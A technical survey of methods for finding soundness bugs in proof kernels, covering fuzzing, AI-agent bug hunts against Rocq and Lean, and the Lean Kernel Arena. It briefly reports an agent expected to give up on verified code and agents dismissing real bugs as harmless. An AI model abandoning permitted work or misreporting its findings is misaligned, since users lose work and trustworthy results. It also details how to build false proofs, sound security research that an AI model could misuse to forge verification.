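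Duplicate names are dangerous because declarations refer to each other by name. Suppose a file defines a proposition, proves it, and then defines a different proposition under the same name. If the checker let the new definition replace the old one, the theorem would appear to prove the new proposition.

Something similar happened by accident in December 2025. As Bailey explains in *docs for kernel type checking rules for Lean.Expr* (Xue, 2025), the older format could not represent names that contained white space. By then Mathlib had two names that differed only in white space. The exporter wrote them incorrectly, and a run-time check in nanoda stopped with an error. Bailey was already planning the move to JSON, which avoids the problem.

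The exporter can also produce some invalid declarations without editing. Lean's `unsafe` keyword allows definitions that break some of the logic's rules, for instance by never terminating. The exporter normally omits them, but WuProver's *lean4export*, a copy of the official tool, has a documented option to include them as negative examples for testing other programs.

When the correct verdict on an edit depends on the file, the tester often has no practical way to determine it. If a mutation redirects a reference inside a proof with thousands of nodes, the old and new expressions may still be definitionally equal, though showing this may take a long computation. They may also be two proofs of the same proposition, which are interchangeable. In practice, the tester needs a second checker for comparison, and even then, in some disagreements neither checker will be clearly right. Lean Kernel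 Arena includes 30 corner cases for which it treats both acceptance and rejection as reasonable.

### Fuzzing without knowledge of the format

General-purpose fuzzers have no built-in model of proofs. They flip bits, delete bytes and splice files together. Most modern ones are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program each input runs, keep any input that reaches new code, and mutate it further. This lets a fuzzer gradually discover a simple file format by itself.

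When a fuzzer changes bytes in an export file, it often breaks the JSON, and the parser rejects the result. Changing a letter in a name often has no effect, because the file spells out each part of a name once and refers to it by number afterward. Changing a digit is more useful because it may redirect a reference or alter a variable, but the fuzzer does this only by chance.

Program verifiers provide some evidence of how much this matters. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) used several kinds of fuzzer to test VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs. Coverage-guided fuzzing without a grammar found no bugs, and most of the inputs they inspected failed in the parser. Inputs generated from a grammar reached later stages and revealed several crashes. Adding coverage guidance to grammar-based generation slightly reduced code coverage, apparently because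 of the overhead.

These comparisons used runs of only five minutes, so a byte-level fuzzer might do better with more time. The results also varied between tools, and grammar-free fuzzing did find three issues, two of them new, in another verifier, VeriFast. Nauta and colleagues looked only for crashes, not for wrong verdicts.

Coverage guidance is less useful for soundness bugs because many of them are missing checks, which have no code to cover. If a fuzzer has already covered the surrounding code, an input that the missing check would have rejected adds no coverage, so the fuzzer discards it.

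### Fuzzing a verified program written in Lean

Byte-level fuzzing is much better suited to finding memory errors, as a test in April 2026 showed. The target was lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

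Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had an AI agent based on Claude look for faults in the code. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not discover that the code was verified and give up. He also removed an optional link to the ordinary C version of zlib. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel on several compression formats and the code that reads archives, starting from 359 seed files and continuing for about 19 hours. It used tools that detect invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour.

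After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found no memory fault in the code compiled from Lean, but it had found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. When a program requested an array close to the largest size a 64-bit number can express, the size calculation wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved far too little memory, and reading data into the array could write past its end. Gopinathan reported that every Lean version to date had this fault, and a fix was awaiting review when he wrote.

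The fuzzers also made the archive reader, which no theorem covered, run out of memory by giving it a file whose stated size was enormous.

The clean result for the compiled code is probably due in large part to Lean itself, which is designed to prevent memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved correct. The tools that Gopinathan lists check for crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that silently returned the wrong data could have passed.

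zlib is a compression library, not a proof kernel, but some of the findings apply to checkers that are themselves Lean programs, including lean4lean and con-leche. Their proofs also assume that the runtime works correctly, and the runtime is one of several places beneath the verified code where a fault could matter. A byte-level fuzzer is a sensible way to test a checker's file reader and the runtime under it. It is unlikely to reveal much about whether the checker compares universe levels correctly.

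### Mutating proofs against a verified checker

A second campaign came much closer to testing a proof kernel. It tested a proof checker for the Linux kernel, which is the core of an operating system and unrelated to proof assistant kernels. Linux lets users load small programs in a format called eBPF, but only after an analysis finds them safe. The analysis sometimes rejects a safe program because it loses track of how two values are related. BCF, a research extension of Linux, lets the user supply a proof of safety in such cases. The proof checker, about 5,500 lines of C, then decides whether the proof is correct, and a mistake could let an unsafe program into the most privileged part of the system.

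In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) present a replacement for this checker, which they proved sound in Lean. While doing so, they found 13 bugs in the original, some when a proof about one of its rules failed, some by comparing its code with their specification, and others by fuzzing both checkers together.

A BCF proof, called a certificate, is structured much like an export file. It contains numbered terms followed by numbered steps. Each step names a rule and refers to terms or earlier steps by number. The final step must derive a contradiction from the assumption that the program breaks a safety condition.

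The fuzzing worked as follows:

1. The seeds were 1,697 certificates of less than 64 KiB from BCF's own collection, plus six captured from a running Linux kernel.
2. The fuzzer flipped raw bytes, but it also replaced whole terms, whole steps and references to earlier terms.
3. Both checkers ran on each mutant, and the code coverage of the BCF checker guided the choice of further mutations.
4. The test program compared the checkers step by step. It also recorded crashes, memory errors, leaks and runs longer than ten seconds.

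Four half-hour runs with four parallel workers each tested about 64 million certificates.

Comparing the checkers step by step can catch bugs that a comparison of final verdicts would miss, because a random edit will usually break a proof somewhere. If the BCF checker wrongly accepted step 10 and then correctly rejected step 12, both checkers would reject the certificate. Keel's proof also makes the disagreements easier to interpret. If BCF accepts a step that Keel rejects, either BCF has a bug or the step is valid but outside Keel's specification. Cai and colleagues read each of these steps by hand.

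Fuzzing found five of the 13 bugs and rediscovered two faulty rules already exposed by failed proofs. Three of the five involved missing checks on what a step's numbers or terms referred to. Reading the code around two of these turned up more cases the fuzzer had missed.

Only fuzzing found the other two bugs. One was an unsound rule that reordered the parts of an expression even when their order mattered. The other was a crash in the code that reports a rejected step, which happened after the checker had correctly rejected the step. Someone checking the logical rules could easily overlook error-reporting code, but a fuzzer runs it constantly because most mutants are invalid.

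Cai and colleagues do not credit fuzzing with the remaining six bugs. Triggering at least one of them requires a term nested far more deeply than a few edits to an ordinary certificate are likely to produce. Proof and fuzzing seem to complement each other fairly naturally, since a failed proof can expose a rare numerical case in a rule and fuzzing can expose faults in code that nobody thought to examine.

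Keel did not crash, hang, leak memory or trigger a memory-error report on any of the 64 million certificates. Its soundness proof relies on assumptions about how the C compiler and the test machine behave, and the test adds some evidence that those assumptions hold.

### What a similar test of Lean would need

The BCF checker is not a proof assistant kernel either. Its terms are truth values, fixed-size numbers and simple lists, with no inductive types, universe levels or user-defined functions. It was also recent research code, so we can't use its 13 bugs to estimate how many remain in Lean's kernel. But the method should also work for Lean, since an export file is also a list of numbered entries, and Lean has several checkers to compare.

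For Lean, con-leche could replace Keel, although its rejections will probably be harder to interpret because definitional equality is undecidable. Comparing verdicts on separate declarations would be a reasonable substitute for comparing proof steps. A more detailed test could also compare the types the checkers compute for each subterm.

Speed is a serious obstacle. The BCF campaign ran about 2,200 certificates per second on each worker, while the official Lean kernel needs about 0.4 seconds of processor time for an export of Lean's most basic definitions, according to Lean Kernel Arena. At that rate, 64 million mutants would take about nine months on one processor. A complete export of Mathlib is unusable as a seed because Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists it at 5.9 GB and 112 million lines, and the official kernel takes 34 minutes to check it.

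A tester would therefore do better with small seeds. The exporter can write out selected declarations and only their dependencies, and many interesting cases fit into a few kilobytes. The tester could also load a valid environment into memory once and submit a different mutated declaration each time. This would avoid most of the repeated work, but the tester would have to restore the environment after every mutant the kernel accepts, because one bad declaration could affect the verdicts on all later ones.

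## Using language models to look for kernel bugs

A fuzzer can find kernel bugs without a hypothesis about what might be wrong, but it needs a great many inputs. The campaign against the BCF checker ran about 64 million certificates and found five new bugs. A language model can instead read the kernel's source code, identify places where a check might be missing, and write a few inputs to test them.

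The type checker for the toy language in *Bonsai* doesn't check that the two branches of an `if` have the same type. A random generator exposes this bug only if it happens to produce the right kind of program, and an exhaustive generator has to enumerate programs until it reaches one. A person or language model with access to the checker's source can see that the check is missing and write a program whose branches have different types.

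### From a guess to a proof of False

For a real kernel, the search goes roughly like this:

1. The model reads the source code along with reports of past bugs, which show what kinds of mistake the developers have made before.
2. It picks a rule of the logic and looks for the code that enforces it. If some case seems to slip through, for instance because an optimisation returns early, the model has a guess to test.
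3. It writes a declaration that the logic forbids and that should fall into the gap.
4. It submits the declaration to the kernel. If the kernel rejects it, the error message often shows which check caught it, and the model revises the guess or drops it.
5. If the kernel accepts the declaration, the model tries to build on it until it reaches a proof of False.

The last step avoids much of the oracle problem because the model tries to prove False, and a kernel that accepts such a proof without extra axioms is clearly wrong. It also matters less that language models are often confidently wrong, since the kernel will reject a proof based on a bad guess. It is more serious if the model wrongly labels suspicious code harmless, because nothing corrects that mistake.

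A former security researcher quoted by Willison (2026) thinks that looking for security holes may be the software task best suited to language models, because the holes follow patterns, there is a huge public record of them, and the model can use a tool to check whether an attempt worked. These reasons apply fairly well to proof kernels, although the public record of kernel bugs is far smaller.

### Stérin's experiment

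Tristan Stérin, a computer scientist, tried this approach on Rocq and Lean in March 2026, using agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. An agent is a model that can run commands and act on the results.

Stérin reused the setup of an earlier experiment, run with the Rocq specialist Yannick Forster, that tested how well the model writes proofs. Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that the model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about the running times of four-state Turing machines, with no human input beyond the prompt. About 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. This skill also helps with finding bugs, because a guess about the kernel is of little use unless the model can write code that reaches the suspect check.

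For the kernel search, Stérin gave the agents a list of past bugs and tips from experts. The search took about 72 hours of compute and produced ten proofs of False:

| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

The agents also found faults that did not lead to a proof of False, including an integer truncation in Lean.

The three proofs against nanoda and lean4lean are less alarming than those against Rocq. Lean users normally run the official kernel and use the other two to double-check its result, so a false proof would have to get past the official kernel as well. But the three proofs show that those checkers can be wrong, and that a model can find inputs on which two checkers for the same logic disagree.

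### Termination checks in Rocq

The Rocq bugs were mainly in two parts of the kernel, the guard checker and the module system. The guard checker makes sure that recursive functions terminate. Lean's kernel has no equivalent, because Lean translates recursive functions that appear in proofs into calls to recursors before passing them to the kernel. Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly, as "fixpoints", so it must check each one.

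Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, define addition in essentially this way:

```
Fixpoint add (x y : nat) {struct x} : nat :=
  match x with
  | O => y
  | S k => add k (S y)
  end.
```

The annotation `{struct x}` marks `x` as the argument that shrinks. If `x` is the successor of `k`, the function calls itself on `k`, which is one smaller. This can happen only finitely many times before `x` reaches zero. The other argument grows at every call, but that doesn't affect termination.

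Tan and Forster also show what goes wrong without the check:

```
#[bypass_check(guard)]
Fixpoint boom (n : nat) : False := boom n.
```

The function is declared to turn any number into a proof of False, but it only calls itself on the same number forever. All its types are correct. Rocq accepts it only because the first line turns off the guard checker. If a bug made Rocq accept such a function with the checker on, `boom 0` would be a proof of False.

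The check is easy for `add` but gets complicated when one recursive function contains another. Suppose an outer function processes a tree, and an inner one goes through the list of branches at each node. The guard checker must track which values inside the inner function are smaller than the original tree. An argument is called uniform if the inner function passes it unchanged in every recursive call. A uniform argument that is smaller than the tree at the start stays smaller, so the outer function can safely call itself on it.

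VulnCheck's security advisory *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a bug in this part of the code and credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. To decide whether an argument was uniform, the guard checker looked only at the calls each inner function made to itself and ignored the calls that two inner functions made to each other. If neither function called itself, the checker had no calls to examine and treated every argument as uniform, including any that grew. The kernel could then accept a function that never terminates, which could be used to prove False.

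This is a typical missing check. The code correctly handles every call it checks, but it misses one arrangement that rarely occurs in ordinary developments. A reader who asks which calls the loop covers has a fair chance of noticing the gap.

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes another bug credited to Stérin and Brossard. When a recursive function passes itself as an argument to another function, the guard checker has to check how that function uses it. The checker did this for ordinary definitions, but if the other function was itself recursive, it did not follow the call. A function could therefore call itself on a value that was not smaller without being detected. According to VulnCheck, neither bug requires any axioms or unsafe settings. `Print Assumptions`, which lists what a theorem depends on, reports nothing unusual for the resulting proofs.

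Rocq 9.2.0, released in March 2026, contains the fixes. The guard checker was already a known trouble spot. Rocq's release notes for version 9.1.0, from September 2025, list three inconsistencies in it:

- It did not check all the arguments of a recursive function for unsafe uses of the function.
- It checked nested case distinctions incompletely.
- It simplified terms incorrectly across a recursive function.

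The agents had a list of past bugs, which gave them good reason to start with the guard checker. Their success there came partly from finding bugs similar to known ones. Finding these bugs was still useful, because the developers had missed them during months of repairs to this code.

Formal verification would not have caught these bugs either. Researchers have verified a type checker for Rocq, but their proof assumes that evaluation always terminates and that the guard checker, which it takes as a parameter, has certain properties. The proof does not establish whether the guard checker in use satisfies those assumptions.

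### Modules and hidden settings

Rocq's *The Module System* describes modules as a way to structure large developments. A module is a named collection of definitions, theorems and other modules. A functor is a module with a parameter. For example, someone can write a theory of sorting for any type with an ordering, then apply it to numbers by supplying a module with the numbers and their ordering. The kernel has to check that the supplied module provides everything the functor requires, with the right types, and then substitute it for the parameter throughout. A mistake in either step can make a theorem about one definition appear to be about another.

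Modules can also affect the kernel's settings. Rocq lets users switch off the checking of universe levels for the length of one module. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, the kernel stored this setting in two places and restored only one of them when the module ended. Rocq then reported that the check was on while the kernel ran without it. The bug is credited to Brossard and Gaëtan Gilbert, a Rocq developer, and was not one of Stérin's finds. Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its report of the bug in October 2026 with updated packages of Rocq 9.3.0, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026).

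A fuzzer that submits one declaration at a time to a fresh kernel would never find this bug, because no single declaration causes it. To find it, a fuzzer would have to generate sequences of commands that open modules, change settings and close the modules again, then test whether the kernel still enforces the original rules.

### A field number that wraps around

The integer truncation in Lean is a real programming error that nobody is likely to exploit. Lean identifies the fields of a structure by number, starting from 0. A 32-bit integer can hold 2^32 different values, from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If a program stores a larger number in 32 bits, it keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32:

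| Field number | After truncation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 4,294,967,295 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 4,294,967,296 | 0 |
| 4,294,967,301 | 5 |

A checker that truncates field numbers could therefore confuse field 4,294,967,296 with field 0. If the two fields had different types, the checker might give a value the wrong type, which could lead to a proof of False.

But the confusion can only arise in a structure with more than four billion fields. Even at 50 bytes per field, the declaration would need over 200 GB of memory, and the kernel would still have to check it. So although the bug makes the kernel unsound in theory, it can't be exploited in practice, at least on ordinary computers.

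No fuzzer would find this bug by running the kernel, because no input of reasonable size triggers it. Someone reading the code only has to notice that it stores a large number in a small variable. But reading the code will also turn up many faults of this kind, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

### Why seven and zero do not rank Rocq and Lean

Stérin gives several reasons to be cautious about concluding from his results that Lean's official kernel is sound and Rocq's has many bugs. His tips for Rocq were better than those for Lean, so the agents knew more about where to look. Experts also helped, and it is hard to say how many of the bugs the agents would have found without them.

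The agents also dismissed some real bugs as harmless. This casts more doubt on the zero for Lean than on the seven for Rocq, since the agents may have seen a bug in Lean and failed to follow it up. The universe-level bug that Shastri reported in 2022 could easily have been missed this way, because it first appeared as a wrongly rejected definition and only later led to a proof of False.

The number of proofs of False can also overstate the number of faults, because several proofs may come from a single mistake in the code. According to Rocq's release notes, one repair to the guard checker in Rocq 9.2.0 closed three separate issue reports. One bad design decision in a kernel can also produce many related proofs.

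The two kernels also have different features. Rocq's has a guard checker and a module system with functors, and Lean's has neither. This probably explains part of the difference in counts, and it is an advantage for Lean. But Lean's kernel has complicated parts of its own, such as nested inductive types. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the official kernel within a week. Unless someone introduced both after March, the agents had missed at least one of them.

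Better documentation may also have put Rocq at a disadvantage. Its developers keep a public register of critical bugs. Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, a copy of an older edition, sorts the fixed bugs by the part of the system they affected. A model can learn a lot from such a list. The list should not count against Rocq, because it also helps Rocq's developers and users.

### Searches after March 2026

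Patrick Hulin found the earlier of the two July bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. The bug involved free variables, which are temporary placeholders. When a kernel checks the body of a function, it replaces the function's argument with a free variable and records the variable's type. Free variables have meaning only during the check, so a finished declaration should not contain any.

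The Lean release notes describe the fix as a guard against free variables in opaque values, which the kernel checks once and never unfolds. Without this guard, a malicious metaprogram could submit an opaque declaration containing a free variable and make the kernel accept a proof of False.

The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator checks exported proofs, and it was probably safe because the export format identifies variables only by position and cannot represent a placeholder. A fuzzer working on export files would have missed the bug for the same reason. A fuzzer that called the kernel from a metaprogram could have found it quite easily by putting a free variable into each part of a declaration in turn and checking that the kernel rejected every result.

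Ramana Kumar discovered the next bug, which was more serious. The kernel skipped part of its type check for certain nested inductive types. According to the notes on version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the bug was exploitable even with comparator. Kumar's AI-assisted demonstration also got past nanoda by using a separate bug in an older version of that checker.

The two bugs came to light within about a week of each other. According to a skybrian-links summary of de Moura's postmortem, Kumar thinks the timing was chance but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had only just become available. The two explanations are compatible, and both give developers a reason to hurry, because a published bug report can be used to direct a model's search and a fix protects only those who install it.

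OpenAI reported further bugs in August 2026. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits described a fault in Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string, which its researchers found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. They used the fault to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 displayed with blue check marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that this is not a kernel soundness bug. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the first release candidate of 4.34.0 fixes it. A model told to look for false proofs will use any weakness it can find, so someone testing the kernel has to check whether the fault is in the kernel or elsewhere.

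All these searches concern Rocq and Lean, so they don't show how Isabelle, the HOL systems or Agda (another proof assistant based on dependent types) would do under similar scrutiny. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* discusses Kumar's false proof and acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

### What each method is likely to miss

Language models are best at finding missing checks, which coverage-guided fuzzers handle badly. They can also construct elaborate inputs. Triggering the uniform-argument bug required a recursive function containing at least two others that called each other but never themselves. A random generator would rarely produce this combination, and the smallest example is probably too large to find by exhaustive enumeration.

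Fuzzing is better than a language model at finding faults that nobody would think to look for, such as the crash in the BCF checker's error reporting. A model searching for unsound rules would be unlikely to examine that code. A model that learns from past bugs will also tend to look for similar ones. A fuzzer doesn't have that bias, although its generator may introduce others.

A fuzzer's coverage is also much easier to state than a language model's. After a fuzzer has tested a kernel on all 168,921 pairs of small universe levels, we know whether the kernel gives the right verdict on those pairs. If a model spends 72 hours on the same code and finds nothing, the code may be correct or the model may have misread it, and another run or a newer model may give a different result.

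Language models and fuzzing work well together. When a model finds one gap, a generator can try thousands of variations to see whether the fix covers them all, which seems particularly worthwhile for the guard checker. A model can also take a disagreement a fuzzer has found between two checkers and try to turn it into a proof of False. If it succeeds, the developers know they have a soundness bug; otherwise they still have to work out from the rules which checker was right.

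## Comparing independent checkers for Lean

Lean has more than enough independent checkers for differential testing, and they all read the same export format. The hard part is interpreting their verdicts, since two checkers may disagree because one ran out of memory or agree because one is a copy of the other.

### One export, many checkers

A comparison goes like this:

1. Export the development once with lean4export, and note the versions of Lean and the exporter.
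2. Run every checker on that same file, each in a fresh process with the same limits on time and memory.
3. Record one of five outcomes for each checker: accept, reject, decline, crash or timeout.
4. Compare the outcomes, and examine every disagreement.

Not every pair of outcomes deserves the same attention:

| Checker A | Checker B | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | Find the declaration that B rejects and check it against the rules |
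| Accept | Decline | Nothing learned from B, so try another checker |
| Accept or reject | Timeout | Run B again with more time or a smaller file |
| Accept or reject | Crash | Fix the crash in B, then repeat the run |
| Reject | Reject | Make sure that both reject the same declaration |
| Accept | Accept | Nothing to examine, though both may be wrong |

Noting versions when comparing checkers avoids some false alarms. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean compares Lean's most basic definitions with the ones it expects, so it works properly only with the Lean version it was built for. In February 2026, Joachim Breitner moved some test files to a newer Lean version because nanoda needed a fix in one of them, and lean4lean then started declining tests.

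Memory limits can also change a verdict. nanoda gives each thread a fixed 16 MiB of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The Arena raises this to 256 MiB because some tests need deeper recursion.

### Why a crash must not count as a rejection

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena's setup for nanoda does not separate rejections from other failures and reports them all as "rejected". A crash on an invalid file therefore looks like a correct answer, and nobody has a reason to investigate it, so nanoda's perfect score on the invalid tests could include a few crashes. Crashes on valid files are more likely to be found, because they look like completeness bugs. The results do list two declines and two timeouts, so the setup reports at least some failures separately.

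A crash is easy to mistake for a rejection. In the Arena, a checker that rejects a file exits with code 1, as the results for Lean Kernel Arena's *always-reject* show, and one that declines exits with code 2. But a Python or Java program that stops on an unexpected error also exits with code 1 by default, so a checker written in either language has to catch such errors and exit with a different code.

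The Arena counts crashes and timeouts as declines. For example, the checker sokonanoda crashes on the invalid test `loose-bvar-value` and gets no credit for it.

Pairing each invalid file with a valid one that differs only slightly helps detect rejections for the wrong reason. If a checker crashes in code that both files use, it will fail on the valid file too. The Arena has eight valid files with invalid counterparts, such as `nat-lit-add` and `nat-lit-add-bad`, and nanoda gives the right verdict on all of them. These results are better evidence of soundness than correct verdicts on the same number of invalid files alone.

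The Arena has also used dummy checkers as controls. One accepts everything, another rejects everything, and a third only parses the file. The one that rejects everything gets all the invalid tests right, so a soundness score means little without a completeness score.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner opened the Arena in January 2026. It compares checkers only on export files, and he deliberately excluded attacks that use Lean source code or binary library files. By late February it had five checkers, including his own simple checker, mini. He offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in it, because each hole would point to a missing test. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* has an early copy of the results, with 49 invalid and 102 valid tests. By late November the Arena had 36 checkers, 97 invalid tests and 150 valid ones, plus 30 corner cases with no required verdict.

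The tests fall into four broad groups:

| Group | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Real developments | 9 | 0 |
| Tutorial | 94 | 47 |
| Performance | 38 | 8 |
| Other small tests | 9 | 42 |

The real developments range from Lean's most basic definitions to all of Mathlib, and include con-leche, the verified checker. The tutorial tests are meant for people writing a new checker. Each test is a small environment that exercises one feature. The tests start with a simple definition and go on to inductive types, recursors, projections and definitional equality. Breitner reported in the Lean Kernel Arena discussion that writing these tests had already helped find and fix bugs in nanoda and lean4lean.

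Many of the other small tests target specific mistakes. For example, `constlevels` checks for a fault in the official kernel, whose code for unfolding definitions had undefined behaviour, meaning that C++ does not define what the program should do.

Without the few files over 10 MB, the suite is an 8.4 MB download with 140 valid and 97 invalid tests. It would also make a good seed set for a mutation fuzzer, since most files are only a few kilobytes.

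The Arena runs in rounds. During a round, its maintainers rebuild the results whenever a checker or test changes, and they archive the results and tests at the end. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds*, scores are comparable only within a round, because the checkers, the tests and the Lean version all change between rounds. The scores below are provisional because they come from a round that was still in progress.

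### Scores in late November 2026

These are the results for seven of the 36 checkers:

| Checker | Language | Invalid: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid: accepted / rejected / declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| official (4.35.0) | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 min |
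| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 min |
| ind-models | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 36.0 min |
| kiota | Rust | 95 / 0 / 2 | 147 / 0 / 3 | 36.8 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | Timeout |

The Lean Kernel Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. It calculates times by counting processor instructions and assuming six billion per second, so the times do not depend on the machine. They also ignore parallel processing, so nanoda, which uses four threads, can finish sooner than its calculated time.

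Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept no invalid test. The other nine wrongly accept a test 29 times in total, and 16 of these cases are on the five tests whose names suggest they involve nested inductive types. Six checkers accept the same invalid file, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. The official kernel's more serious bug in July 2026 also involved nested inductive types, so a tester with limited time should probably start with them.

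A checker that declines unsupported input can still be unsound. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, because it declines anything outside the part of Lean it supports. The checker, which is written in Vow, a new programming language intended for AI agents, still accepts two invalid tests, one with a nested inductive type and one whose inductive type uses an undeclared universe variable. In both cases, it treats the input as supported and misses the error. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a checker that runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine. It declines 11 invalid and 44 valid tests and gives no wrong verdicts.

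### The seven valid files that lean4lean rejects

lean4lean's seven errors are all completeness errors. It rejects every invalid test, but it also rejects two real developments, called `navier-stokes-euler` and `reachability`, and five performance tests.

The official kernel and lean4lean disagree about `navier-stokes-euler`, and the fault is almost certainly in lean4lean, because nanoda and the formally verified con-leche both accept all seven files. Without those two results, a tester would have to consider a soundness bug in the official kernel.

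The Arena counts lean4lean's rejections of some invalid files as correct, but they are little evidence that lean4lean would detect the errors in those files. The official kernel takes 14.0 seconds to accept the valid test `proj-applied-struct` and about 4.9 seconds to reject its invalid counterpart, while lean4lean rejects both after about 0.78 seconds. lean4lean also rejects both versions of `unfold-before-literal`, taking 775 milliseconds for each. In each pair, it probably stops at the same point in both files, without reaching the error that makes one of them invalid.

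### A wrong rule for the natural numbers

One of the Arena's invalid tests, `nat-rec-rules`, has exposed a soundness bug in a widely used checker. It is only 128 lines long. The recursor for the natural numbers takes a value `z` for zero and a function `s` for the step from `k` to `k + 1`. It should compute by these two rules:

```
Nat.rec z s 0       = z
Nat.rec z s (k + 1) = s k (Nat.rec z s k)
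```

An export file includes these rules, and the test file replaces the second with a wrong one:

```
Nat.rec z s (k + 1) = z
```

With this rule, every function defined by recursion returns its value at zero, whatever the input. Addition shows how that leads to a contradiction:

1. Lean defines `n + m` by recursion on `m`, and the value for `m = 0` is `n`. Under the wrong rule, `n + (k + 1)` therefore computes to `n`, for any `n` and `k`.
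2. This gives a general theorem that `n + (k + 1) = n`. With `n = 2` and `k = 2`, it says that `2 + 3 = 2`.
3. When both numbers are known, the checker does not use the recursor at all. It uses built-in arithmetic, which correctly gives `2 + 3 = 5`.
4. So `2 = 5`, and a proof of False follows.

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, nanoda accepted such a proof until the bug was fixed. A checker should build the correct rules itself and compare them with the ones in the file. If it accidentally compares the file's rules with themselves, the comparison always succeeds, even when the rules are wrong.

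Checking Mathlib would not have revealed this bug. The official exporter writes the correct rules, so a checker that copies them without verifying them still computes correctly. The bug appears only with a file that someone has edited or written by hand.

A checker can give wrong results when its built-in arithmetic disagrees with the definitions in the file. The Java checker tenet-jvm currently rejects the valid test file `nat-log2-not-native` and accepts the invalid `nat-log2-not-native-bad`. Judging by the names, it probably uses its own fast binary logarithm even where the file defines the function differently. lean4lean checks Lean's basic definitions before relying on built-in arithmetic for them, presumably to avoid this problem.

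### Disagreements that nobody can settle yet

Sometimes two checkers disagree and neither is clearly wrong, because Lean's logic has no complete written specification to settle the matter. In the Arena's first weeks, Breitner asked whether the specification is whatever the official kernel does, including its odd behaviour in rare cases.

In one such case, on the day the Arena opened, nanoda accepted a declaration labelled "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. James Hanson, a forum user, doubted that this mattered, since a type checker treats theorems and definitions almost the same way. Breitner agreed that it could not lead to a proof of False, but thought checkers should follow the official kernel on such points because there was no better standard. Chris Bailey added the missing check to nanoda within the hour.

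Other cases come from known limits of definitional equality. In one group of corner cases, the official kernel accepts two related files and rejects a third. Judging by their names, the first two show that A equals B and that B equals C, and the third shows that A equals C, which should follow mathematically from the others. But the kernel cannot decide every true equality, so it must fail on some, and another checker may reasonably fail on different ones.

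The official kernel also keeps changing, which makes it less practical as a specification. The Arena tests both version 4.35.0 and a development version from 14 November. The two versions give different verdicts on seven of the 30 corner cases, and the development version also accepts two files on which 4.35.0 times out. A tester who reports a disagreement with the official kernel should therefore give the kernel's exact version and also try the latest one.

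### How independent the checkers are

The Arena's 36 entries come from far fewer independent programs. Two entries are versions of the official kernel. Judging by their names, many of the others are translations or variants of one another, such as the three tenet checkers in C#, Haskell and Java. Counting each such family once leaves about 26 programs, but the true number is lower because some checkers with unrelated names share code.

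lean4lean is the clearest example. It follows the C++ kernel so closely that the Arena's own description says it is not really independent and probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs. The bug of July 2026 that affected both was one of these. A tester who finds that the two agree has learned mostly that Carneiro translated the code correctly.

nanoda has descendants too. sonanoda, which has since left the Arena's table, was a fork that tried out a shortcut. Suppose a checker compares `f a h b` with `f a' h' b'`, where `h` and `h'` are proofs. Normally the checker only has to confirm that `h` and `h'` prove the same proposition, which makes them equal in Lean. sonanoda skipped even that. If both expressions are well-typed and the other arguments match, the two proofs must have the same type anyway. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on having checked both expressions beforehand.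 Forks like this are a good way to test an optimisation, but they inherit whatever mistakes nanoda makes elsewhere.

kiota's description states explicitly that it is not a fork of nanoda. Besides deriving the recursor rules itself, kiota works out which recursors may use a special rule, known as K, that lets the recursor for equality and a few similar propositions compute without examining the proof. An export file marks these recursors with a flag, and a false flag could be as dangerous as a false rule. The Arena has two tests whose names suggest exactly this lie, and no checker currently accepts either.

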